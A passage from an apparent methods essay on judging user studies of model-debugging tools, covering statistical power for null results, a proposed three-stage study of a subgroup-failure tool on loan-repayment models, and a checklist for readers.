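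A paper with a null result should report how large an effect it could have missed. *Bloom* (2025), which tests a language-model tool for changing people's behaviour, reports that with 54 participants it could reliably detect a difference between groups only if that difference was at least 0.78 standard deviations. It also describes its comparisons between groups as underpowered.

Kruschel and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from fewer people. Participants with the chatbot answered 34% of the questions about the model's errors correctly, compared with 31% for those with the fixed page. They wrote that they would not expect a much larger sample to change the result substantially. But their published test statistic implies an interval for the chatbot's effect from about 7 points worse to 13 points better, so the study doesn't rule out an improvement from 31% to 44%, which would matter.

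### A model study for a subgroup tool

Researchers could test whether a tool like Divisi helps a lender whose model predicts which borrowers will repay. They could measure hypotheses about the model's failures, reliance and corrections in three stages, and report each result separately.

In the first stage, data scientists who evaluate models at work and did not help design the tool use both the tool and the comparison notebook. Each participant uses a different loan dataset and model with the tool than with the notebook, and the researchers balance the order and the pairings across participants. Besides its natural errors, each model has two planted failures, one described by a single condition and the other by three. The data also contain two misleading groups. The model appears to do badly on one only by chance, and its errors on the other come from a correlated variable, as with the older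 people who were more often self-employed.

Participants have 40 minutes to write up to five failure hypotheses per dataset, each with a suspected cause. Graders who don't know which tool produced a hypothesis turn it into a rule that picks out a group of cases. The researchers then compare the model's error rate inside and outside that group on data nobody has seen. Before the study starts, they set the minimum difference in error rate and the minimum group size, and decide how to count hypotheses that match too few cases to test. They report the number and share of correct hypotheses, how many planted failures participants found, and how often participants fell into the traps. They report both the number and the share because someone who writes one safe hypothesis would score well on the share alone, and someone who writes five guesses might score well on the number.

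If the aim is to detect a rise from 40% to 55% correct, and the change within each person has a standard deviation of 35 points, the study needs about

7.85 × 35² / 15² ≈ 43

people. The researchers might recruit 50 to allow for dropouts, and should report how many people dropped out while using each tool. With only two datasets, the result might not hold for others.

The second stage tests reliance with loan officers, because they act on the predictions. The researchers turn the data scientists' hypotheses into warnings, including the false ones, since a real lender wouldn't know which were false. One group of officers sees warnings from the tool, another sees warnings from the notebook, and a third sees no warnings. Each officer judges new applications alone, then sees the model's prediction and gives a final answer. The model should err about as often in the test as it does in practice.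 Kruschel and colleagues used equal numbers of accurate and poor predictions, and acknowledge that this may have distorted how reliable the model seemed. The researchers score the number of correct final answers on Guo and colleagues' scale, and report results separately for the weak subgroups and for everyone else.

In the third stage, the data scientists correct the models, again using the tool for one and the notebook for the other. They can retrain as often as they like but must submit one final version. The researchers test the original and final models on a complete set of cases not used in the first two stages or in retraining. They compare overall accuracy and the error rate of every group that matters, including groups the original model served well. As another baseline, a program makes the same number of random changes and keeps the version that scores best on the data participants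 could see. If people with the tool can't beat this program, their gains may come from having many attempts.

Few teams would have the resources to run all three stages. The first would be a useful study by itself, as long as the researchers claimed only that the tool helps people describe failures correctly.

### A checklist for readers

1. Were the participants the people the tool is for, and did any of them help to design it?
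2. Did they have to find something themselves, or did the researchers lead them to it?
3. Was the comparison something people would really use, with equal time and training?
4. Did the researchers know the right answers or check claims on fresh data, and did they count false alarms?
5. Did they measure what the paper claims to improve, or only what people thought of the tool?
6. If the paper claims a better model, did the test use untouched data and report results for each subgroup?
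7. Did the analysis allow for several answers from the same person or about the same example?
8. If the paper reports no difference, how large a difference could it have missed?
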